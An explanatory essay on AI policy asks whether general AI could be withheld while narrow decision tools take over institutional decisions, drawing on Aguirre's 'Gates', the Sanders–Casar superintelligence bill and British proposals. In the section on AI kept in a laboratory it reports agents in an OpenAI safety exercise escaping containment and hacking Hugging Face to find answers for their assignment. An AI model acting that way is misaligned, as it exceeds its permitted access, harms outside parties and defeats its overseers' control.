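# Could General AI Be Withheld While Narrow Decision Tools Gain Control of Society?

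## The question and the notions it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that combines autonomy, breadth and competence at or above the level of capable humans. Many large technology companies are trying to build it. Some critics want governments to stop them but still allow specialised, or narrow, systems that forecast, score and recommend. If those critics succeeded, a society might choose to have no general AI while relying on narrow systems for more and more of its decisions.

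A narrow system is competent, perhaps superhuman, within a limited range of tasks. The narrow systems that matter most here are decision-support systems, which produce a score, forecast or recommendation for a person or institution to weigh, such as a risk score for a judge or a credit rating for a bank. The worry is that people will stop weighing this output and just follow it. Judges would still sign orders and ministers would still sign budgets, but the software's output would determine their contents. Some people see this future as the safe alternative to general AI. Others expect it to collapse, or fear it in its own right.

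The scenario requires two developments at once. Governments or companies must withhold general AI, meaning that they choose not to build it although they could, and narrow systems must gain real influence over institutions. The scenario can therefore be no more likely than successful withholding. Evidence that decision tools are spreading does little by itself to make the scenario more likely, because narrow systems could well gain influence without general AI being withheld.

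Whether this future would be stable is a separate question. A stable arrangement persists because something counters the pressures to leave it. Companies could profit from general AI and states could gain a military advantage from it, so a society without it would be stable only if something kept countering those pressures.

An arrangement is sustainable if it lets a society meet its needs and keep the ability to change course. Stability does not guarantee this. A society whose officials have forgotten how to work without their scoring systems might be very stable because nobody can find a way out. A sustainable arrangement can also be unstable. For example, people might live well under a ban on general AI, but the ban could collapse within a year if one country defected.

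### General AI as a combination of three properties

People often define AGI as "human-level AI". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre questions this phrase because people differ so much in their ability at any given task that no single human level exists. He adds that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine can be far ahead of people on one and well behind on another. Aguirre also mentions leaked documents that reportedly show a commercial contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tying AGI to a financial threshold of $100 billion.

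Aguirre defines AGI as the combination, at a high level, of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A system can have any one of these without the others. How high the level must be is a matter of choice. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without needing help or oversight, which no individual person can do. In a weaker sense, which requires only average human performance across many tasks, Aguirre counted some chatbots of early 2025 as AGI already. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI and surpasses human ability in nearly all cognitive domains.

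Four kinds of system show how the properties come apart.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Limited: it picks moves, but only inside a game | Very low | Superhuman at chess |
| High-speed trading program | High: it buys and sells with little human review | Very low | High at its one task, largely thanks to speed |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low: the user takes every action | High | High, though uneven |
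| AI agent of late 2026 | High: it carries out long tasks by itself | High | Expert or better at many tasks, though uneven |

A trading program acts with great autonomy but can do nothing except trade. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains this autonomy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time each trading decision takes, the whole process can become at most twice as fast, even if engineers cut the program's share of the time to zero. That limit is a severe disadvantage in a business where microseconds bring in money, so firms involve few people in the decisions.

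A ban on systems with all three properties would leave the chess engine, the trading program and probably the chatbot legal. The agent is harder to classify, because it easily meets the weaker standard for AGI, but whether it meets the full standard depends on how strictly one reads "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

### Narrow or general, tool or agent

Writers on this subject often conflate two distinctions. The first, between narrow and general AI, concerns the range of tasks a system can do. Developers train a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks and have to retrain it for new ones. A general system handles many tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Aguirre links this to predictability. A strong chess program may make moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. A general system may surprise its makers even in the kinds of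 things it can do. Much of the appeal of narrow systems is that a regulator can at least say in advance what they are for.

A tool presents its results to a person, who decides what to do, whereas an agent acts on them itself. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by length and likely traffic and shows the best one on a map. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky had already used the example in an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), where he added that Google Maps does not drive the car unless somebody does the extra work of connecting the two.

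Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, explaining what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent instead carries out A. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps, and that nothing in that version gives the program a reason to deceive anybody.

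Karnofsky thought that AGI itself could run as a tool, answering questions on any subject while people did all the acting. The trading program is the opposite, a narrow agent. The two distinctions, between narrow and general and between tool and agent, therefore give four combinations, and a society "without general AI" would have to decide what to do about a general adviser that never acts. By Aguirre's three properties, such an adviser is not AGI, because it lacks autonomy. The "Tool AI" that Aguirre wants to encourage includes general-purpose systems of roughly human competence, provided people can guarantee their control over them. Such a society might therefore have very capable advisers on nearly everything, as long as they remained advisers. Gwern doubts that they would, arguing that agents outcompete tools.

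Karnofsky's distinction describes the program but not its users, which leaves a gap in the notion of a tool even if every tool remains one. Google Maps only displays a route, but when many drivers follow its suggestions, they change the traffic. Gwern describes such drivers as "appendages" of the tool. They are free to ignore the route, but that freedom has little effect on traffic if hardly anyone uses it.

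### What control is and how people can lose it

Discussions of "loss of control" are usually about an AI system that nobody can restrain. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that this literature seldom defines control. Starting from what people want to achieve, they define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would come anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable.

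Chin and colleagues list four things that a person, company or state needs to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and to replace them when they fail or circumstances change. The second is a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again to see the effect.

The third requirement is a sufficient range of possible responses. Chin and colleagues take it from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A heating system lacks it if it cannot produce enough heat in a blizzard, or if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. A powerful heater that its owner has capped at half strength fails in a blizzard just as a weak one would. Similarly, an appeals office that may overrule a computer's score but never does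 has that response only formally.

Finally, the parts must not work against the whole. A delivery company whose drivers steal the parcels has lost control of its deliveries, even though each driver still controls their truck.

Control is thus always held by somebody, at some level, and it comes in degrees. Control over society is people's practical ability to set the goals of their institutions, correct them and reverse what they do. Chin and colleagues stress that, under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This happens if something disrupts their goals, their loop or their range of responses.

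Traffic routing shows how a town can lose much of its control over a road it still has the right to manage. Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road where two small vehicles may not be able to pass each other. It carries 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day, according to *You Can Get There From Here* in Communications of the ACM. But whenever an accident or other delay held up traffic on the nearby interstate, navigation apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, some in heavy trucks with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and had to be towed. Since 2011 a regional plan had called for keeping diverted traffic on state roads, but the apps did not follow it. Newtown kept its formal authority over the lane, meaning the recognised right to decide, but lost much of its real authority, meaning the effective say over what happened there.

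The town could still set goals, but other requirements of control were failing, including sensing. Traffic engineers had long relied on models that assumed conditions such as nearby population density were stable. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) explains that the apps broke those assumptions while their owners kept the new data from the engineers. Waze, an app that Google owns, has opened its traffic data to local governments, but *Traffic jam by GPS*, a study of the harm that navigation apps do to neighbourhoods, finds that sound decisions remain difficult, partly because the data can be wrong. For example, artists have faked a traffic jam by pulling a wagon full of phones.

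Newtown also responded far too slowly. An app reroutes drivers while they are on the road, but the town studied the problem for about a year before it made Hall Lane a one-way street. The town's goals also conflicted with those of the apps, which served each driver's trip and were not designed to keep the lane quiet.

The combined effect of many drivers following navigation apps may not suit the drivers either. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of real trips and routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They varied the share of drivers who follow the app from zero to 100 per cent. In heavy traffic, when every driver followed the app, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 10 to 14 per cent in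 Rome and 4 to 7 per cent in Milan. Carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers used the apps, but beyond a certain share the benefit often shrank. In Rome it could reverse, and emissions with Bing Maps ended up 9 per cent higher than with no app. Even a TomTom setting that accounts for fuel consumption showed a similar trend.

This is a simulation. The companies keep their algorithms secret, so it assumes that each service optimises every request separately. In the simulation, each city ends up with a traffic pattern that nobody chose, although in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full use.

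No machine gained control of Hall Lane. The routing software had no goal for the street, and it sent trucks there as a by-product of answering thousands of separate requests for a route home. One can object that the companies behind the apps gained influence over Newtown, and in other cases a company may well gain the control that the public loses. The loss was also small, and the one-way sign reversed it. The example is still useful because a narrow tool caused the loss just by doing what its users asked. The larger worry is about courts, budgets and elections, where there may be no higher authority ready to reverse the loss.

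### AI in December 2026

AI in late 2026 can do far more than plan routes. When Aguirre was writing, in March 2025, most released systems could not carry out complex plans that demanded high accuracy, and autonomy lagged behind AI's other properties. By December 2026 the strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Those laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the public leaders. More than a billion people use AI, though the methods for aligning it with human intentions and monitoring it remain imperfect. Withholding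 general AI, which once meant not starting on something distant, now means halting development that is far advanced and, on the weaker definitions of AGI, withdrawing systems that people use every day.

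## What withholding general AI would mean

A society could withhold general AI at three points. It could prevent anyone from building it, let a laboratory build it but keep it there, or let companies sell it but restrict what customers may do with it. Only the first would leave the society without general AI, because in the other two a laboratory or company would already have it.

Some ways of withholding general AI are much easier to undo than others. If nobody has built it, a company that wants it needs researchers, many chips and probably months of training, which gives other people a chance to notice. If a laboratory already has a finished system, a thief or disloyal employee only has to copy the files. If customers already use one under restrictions, the company or its regulator can simply lift the restrictions.

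### General AI in a laboratory or under restrictions

The largest AI laboratories do not always show the public their most advanced systems, as the Office of Rep. George Whitesides pointed out in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. If one of those systems were general AI, life outside the laboratory might still look like the scenario, with courts and ministries using only narrow tools. But the laboratory's staff could have the general system design those tools, and a ministry that bought a forecasting program might depend on general AI without knowing it. The laboratory would also be able to get advice from a general system that nobody else could use.

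AI kept inside a laboratory can also escape, even if it is not general AI in the full sense. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) recounts that during an OpenAI safety exercise in July 2026, more than a thousand of the company's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

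Restricting how a general model is used can come very close to the scenario. A hospital that uses a general model only to read X-rays has, for everyday purposes, a narrow tool. But if the hospital loosens the restriction, letting the model schedule operations and later handle staffing, society moves away from the scenario even though nobody has built anything new.

Withholding can also be temporary. Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, for holding back general AI "at least for a while", until people can build it in a way that is guaranteed to be safe. He thinks the delay would do little harm compared with the risk, since almost everyone would still get the benefits later. Senator Sanders of Vermont wants a permanent ban on superintelligence but only a temporary pause on other advanced AI. A pause has much the same effect as a ban while it lasts,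 except that companies have more reason to keep their teams and chips ready for when it ends.

### Aguirre's closed Gates

Aguirre wants governments to close the "Gates" to any system that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Other systems would remain legal, under varying degrees of supervision. The least worrying have only one of the three properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or skill, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties, such as a passive "oracle" that can answer difficult questions on any subject but takes no action, would have more uses and carry more risk. Aguirre expects that managing them would take major efforts. Tools can still do harm, and he compares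 the difference between them and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

Aguirre also requires that people stay in control, by being centrally involved in what a system does and not delegating key decisions to it. Where a system does act by itself, its developers have to guarantee limits on what it can do. They have to give the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers in other safety-critical fields must. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025, when Aguirre was writing, programmers could prove such things only for quite short programs and simple properties.

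As a definition, the Gates work well for any system that clearly lacks one of the three properties. They are less helpful for a system that has all three to some degree, because the answer then depends on what level counts as "high". Aguirre would bar full AGI but allow general systems at "human but not superhuman level", so a system that did most office work better than most people, but worse than the top experts, could remain legal. It would become illegal if its developers improved it until it matched those experts at nearly everything, though the only visible change would be better scores on the same tests.

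Aguirre also mentions caps on computing power, which an inspector could check more easily than generality. He judged the permitted tools to be "probably manageable" provided they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. AI agents have improved a great deal since. A government that closed the Gates now would have to choose between withdrawing some of today's products and accepting tools more powerful than those Aguirre had in mind.

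### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the United States Congress on September 23, 2026. It has not become law and is unlikely to pass. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and make violations a crime. It defines superintelligence as either AI that outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work or AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

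The first definition was broader when the sponsors announced the bill three weeks earlier. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" would have made the bill a ban on general AI under almost any definition. The later wording leaves out systems that only equal human performance. If the Act keeps general AI from being built, it does so mainly through two other provisions.

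One of these covers what the bill calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who analysed the text for the magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that the bill lists six and that the ban applies to a system that displays any one of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors named in September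 as a dangerous ability that the bill would ban.

The other provision is a pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (basic calculations). As Stan describes it, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

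People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison in some cases, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the state dissolves the company. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover people who were reckless as well as those who meant to break the law.

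Many AI systems would stay legal. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Neither the ban nor the pause would apply to a system that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, had none of the six traits and did not count as superintelligence. Nearly every program that scores defendants, rates borrowers or forecasts demand for hospital beds meets those conditions.

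The Act's line depends mostly on whether a system has particular dangerous abilities, so it does not separate narrow systems from general ones. Aguirre's line depends on how broad, capable and autonomous a system is. A program that only designs molecules is narrow, but the Act would ban it if it gave real help to somebody designing a chemical weapon. Even a poker program that bluffs might be illegal, depending on how courts read "deceive". A general adviser with none of the six traits could in principle get a charter, provided that it did not beat people in most domains.

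Neither line limits how much an institution may rely on a permitted tool. Aguirre worries about what he calls inappropriate automation, for example in judicial matters and life-and-death decisions, but he leaves it to extensions of existing law. Even if either proposal succeeded completely, a court could still be free to follow a risk score in every case.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician and can do nothing else. It would be legal under the Gates because it has very little generality, even if it worked for weeks without supervision, though Aguirre would then want more care. His plan relies on such systems, since he hopes that AI software for writing proofs will make it possible to verify much more complex programs, and perhaps AI itself. But if the company's mathematician is a language model that can also draft contracts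 and plan a marketing campaign, it is general, however the company describes it, and only a limit on its autonomy or ability would keep it within the Gates.

Under the Act, the theorem prover is not superintelligence, because mathematics is only one domain, but the pause would still apply if its training run was large enough. The six banned traits are a bigger problem for it. Methods of training AI are largely mathematical, and so is the encryption that protects computers. A prover that found a much more efficient training method might "greatly accelerate" AI research, and one that found a weakness in a common cipher might count as able to hack. Its makers could hardly know beforehand whether it would do either. The better the prover is at mathematics, the more likely it is to have a banned trait, even if it still works only in mathematics.

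A general model sold for only one task raises a different problem. An insurer might buy a program that assesses water damage claims using a general model instructed to refuse all other requests. For the insurer's employees, the program is a narrow tool. Under Aguirre's scheme, the model's breadth still counts, and the instruction would matter only if the developer could quantify how often it fails and justify that figure. Aguirre is doubtful about such restrictions when the underlying model is public, because users can remove most safety measures from an open model and generally do.

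The sponsors' September summary would have covered this case, since it included systems that somebody could easily modify. Under the bill as introduced, whether the insurer's program is legal probably depends on what it means for a system to "display" a trait. If a model displays only what it does for customers, the program is legal. But the first trait is a "capacity", and a model that could automate AI research has that capacity even when it is used only to examine photographs of damp ceilings. On that reading, the law would apply to the model whatever the company sells it for, and the insurer would break the law just by possessing a copy.

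The third case is a system that does only AI research. It could be highly autonomous and highly capable, but its range would be limited, so the Gates might allow it, with the great care that Aguirre demands near the threshold. A government would then be permitting a machine that could make illegal general systems easier to build. The Act is clearer here because the first trait on its list covers the research system itself.

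This case is the most practical of the three. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in one week of September 2026, leading laboratories made two separate disclosures about AI increasingly building its own next version. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear criteria for success, so it may not hold for AI research as a whole.

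"Greatly accelerate" doesn't specify how much acceleration counts. A program that completes lines of code and a good search engine both speed up AI research slightly. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, avoids setting a threshold. It would have the government monitor how capable AI systems are becoming at AI research, which is easier to define than a ban but would not withhold any of them.

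### The objection that the Act covers AI already in use

In Reason, Schlangen objects mainly that the Act would make today's AI illegal because of what later AI might do. As evidence, he cites the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, who said when they introduced it that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of six. Schlangen allows that people could argue about whether a doubling in speed, like the one METR measured at Anthropic, amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. But the ability to "automate" research is enough by itself, and the word "greatly" doesn't apply to it. If the sponsors have described the models correctly, their bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories are developing now.

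He also notes that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, appears only once in the bill, which doesn't define it. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" to ban that process. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader Act.

The sponsors do not seem to have answered Schlangen directly. Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI is at most a partial reply, because Schlangen's point is about the most advanced systems. The sponsors could reply better by citing their own announcement, which gives the new department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This suggests that a company might keep a model if it could remove the banned ability, though it is unclear whether developers can do so thoroughly enough. The sponsors could also accept Schlangen's description of the bill but deny that it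 is an objection. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justified the bill by pointing to AI systems that had already escaped their makers' control and hacked other companies, and it would be strange for a law prompted by those systems to exempt them.

Schlangen seems to be right about what the text covers. Whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous one thinks current systems are. Besides withholding something nobody has built, the Act would require companies to give up or alter systems they already have.

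### Whether AGI already exists

The scenario assumes that general AI has not been built. On September 3, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Walker reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, nobody can withhold AGI any longer in the first and strictest sense.

Brockman presented this as a possibility, and his company benefits when people think highly of its products. Others still describe AGI as a future technology. Less than three weeks after the release, Roll Call called both AGI and superintelligence "theoretical" and defined AGI as AI that could equal human reasoning. Aguirre's definitions allow both views, because today's best public agents easily meet his weaker standard for AGI but are still too uneven to clearly meet the full one. The two sides could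 therefore agree on what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Political usage has made the terms even less precise. In September President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A ban has to specify which abilities it covers, because the names no longer make that clear.

If AGI in the weaker sense exists, governments could still stop companies from training stronger systems, which would keep full AGI and superintelligence out of reach for as long as the ban held. They could also limit the autonomy of existing systems by requiring a person to approve each important action. Or they could try to take general systems out of use, though this would be much harder, because people who had downloaded a model could keep their copies and the researchers who made it would still know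 how.

The most plausible version of this scenario today is therefore a society that stops developing general AI before it reaches full AGI. That society would still have very capable general assistants alongside its narrow tools, unless it also withdrew the assistants already in use.

### General systems that need consent while narrow ones act freely

A society might instead keep its general AI systems but require them to get human consent before they act, while letting narrow systems act freely. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman describe this arrangement in one scenario of *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets out ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people.

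This is withholding in the third sense, because general AI exists and the law restricts its use. The rule makes general systems wait for a person's consent because they can do more unexpected things, but it also makes narrow systems more attractive to anyone in a hurry. A bank that needs a signature for every move its general system makes will be slower than a competitor with a narrow trading program, and will probably buy one too. Power companies, armies and advertisers would have similar reasons. Over time, much of the economy's activity could pass to the systems that need no consent, although the general ones might be better at noticing that something was going wrong. A general adviser might warn that several trading programs were about to cause a crash and then have to wait for permission to stop them.

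Human consent may also come to mean less over time. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI system repeatedly gives good advice, but who understands very little of how it gets its results. He asks at what point the executive's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Once that happens, the general system has real authority even though it has no legal right to act. A consent rule could thus leave people with little say over either kind of system, because narrow systems don't need consent and people never refuse it to general ones.

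### Where the dividing line fails

A law needs a test that an inspector can apply, and the word "general" doesn't provide one. Lawmakers can instead base the test on what a system can do, how much computation was used to train it, or what people may use it for.

People worry about what a system can do, but developers can test its abilities only after building it. A developer might train a model for customer service and then find that it can break into computers. On a literal reading of the Act, that developer has already developed a forbidden system, and a court would have to decide whether it was reckless to train the model. Tests can also miss abilities, especially in general systems, because developers do not know everything these systems can do.

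The amount of computation used in training is known in advance, so it is useful for deciding when a company must ask for permission, but it is a poor measure of how many kinds of task a system can do. A weather model trained with 10^25 operations would fall under the pause even though it could only forecast the weather. A general model would be exempt if it needed slightly less, perhaps because its developers had found a more efficient method. Aguirre notes that many of the most capable narrow systems, such as those for speech, images and scientific prediction, use far less computation than his limits would allow. A cap would not affect them for now, but as methods improve, it would have to keep falling to stop the same general systems, and each reduction would bring it closer to the amount that narrow systems use.

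Rules about use are the easiest for the public to understand, and a company can comply with them without changing its model. This also makes the rules weak, because the insurer's water-damage program would need only a new instruction to start giving legal advice. A regulator that applied all of these tests would be judging one system at a time, and would still have to decide what to do about many individually legal systems that work together.

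## Whether a ban would be adopted and would hold

A society that wants to do without general AI has to adopt some kind of ban and keep it for as long as somebody could build the technology. The United States, Britain and China have not adopted one. The proposed bills target superintelligence, or AI that designs its own successors, so even if they passed, they might still allow a general system that only matches human abilities.

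### The bills in the United States

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has little chance in the present Congress. Republicans control it, and lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). At the United Nations in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race in which the United States is well ahead of China, Roll Call reported. Trump could veto the bill, so its sponsors would need his support, a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or a different president.

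Even a modest bill from Trump's own party stalled in September, when the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). But Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

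Some Democrats now want to ban only recursive self-improvement. Casar has called his "skinny bill" on this a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). That Congress first meets in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, has planned a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as a temporary part of a broader package.

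These narrower bans would be easier to pass because they leave existing products alone, but they would also withhold less. A company could still build general AI if people did the research, although it would probably take longer, since AI now does a growing share of that work. A regulator could not tell from a finished model how much of it people designed, so it would have to monitor the laboratory's daily work.

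The idea of a ban has support outside the left. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans, including the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. According to Fortune, current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Act, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

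### Britain's bill and the Manchester Compact

The British bill has a narrower scope. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill applies to systems that could seriously damage national security because they can subvert or sideline the authorities. A general system without that ability would be legal. The bill would also create criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Its first stated purpose, in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom.

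More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is probably decisive, because a bill from an individual MP very rarely becomes law without government support. Ministers are "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

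When the UK government rejected a separate proposal for an emergency switch, it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere or somebody developed it abroad (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises the BBC's report). A minister told the House of Lords that the government's general policy is to have existing regulators supervise most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That policy restricts how people use general AI but does not stop anyone from building it.

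Pressure for more has continued. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate for November 19, the first on the subject in the main chamber, at which Lake, a Welsh MP, planned to call for binding rules. On November 30 Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

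- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands.

None of these forbids anyone to build superintelligence. The first, which requires that people be able to step in, could still amount to a ban if governments enforced it strictly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took the guardrail literally would have to stop those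 systems if nobody could show that people were able to step in. But the G20 includes the United States and China, and a text that both accept will probably let each country judge for itself whether its systems are under control.

### The White House accord and China's position

Trump's administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord makes no system illegal, so a company can keep building general AI even if auditors find it careless.

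China has not proposed a ban either. President Xi Jinping has said that AI will "always remain under human control", and the foreign ministry responded to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) recounts. Chinese official writing has since become less dismissive of the danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

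Xi and Burnham use nearly the same words about human control, which may help diplomats draft a common statement. Their wording commits neither country to stop building general AI, since every government racing to build it expects to control it. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, has asked for something more practical, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". A ban between rivals would need inspections, though inspections alone would not withhold general AI.

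### Public opinion and the choice between a ban and a pause

Voters are more willing than their governments to hold AI back. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads and which campaigns on the issue, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Some 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety and control first, and the second group could support general AI later.

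Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency. But he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the bill neglects harms that AI already causes and is naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, which he fears would let authoritarians manipulate the rules.

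Marcus prefers a rule worded by Aguirre. It would allow narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier to continue, but developers could build more capable, general and autonomous systems "only if and when" they convinced an independent authority that they could control them. Companies would have a reason to invest in safety research, because success would let them proceed. Under a permanent ban, success would let them proceed only if Congress passed a new law.

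Marcus wrote on the day the sponsors announced their bill, when their summary still covered AI that only matched human abilities, so the later text meets part of his complaint about breadth. "Unilateral" is also too strong, because the Act would require the new AI department to seek international agreements, and Sanders and Casar want to use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. His objection to permanence is stronger, though a permanent ban and a conditional pause could look alike in practice. If the AI Security Institute is right about current safety methods, no developer could meet Aguirre's condition today, and nobody knows when one will. A conditional pause could therefore last for decades, while a "permanent" ban passed as an ordinary law could be repealed after one election.

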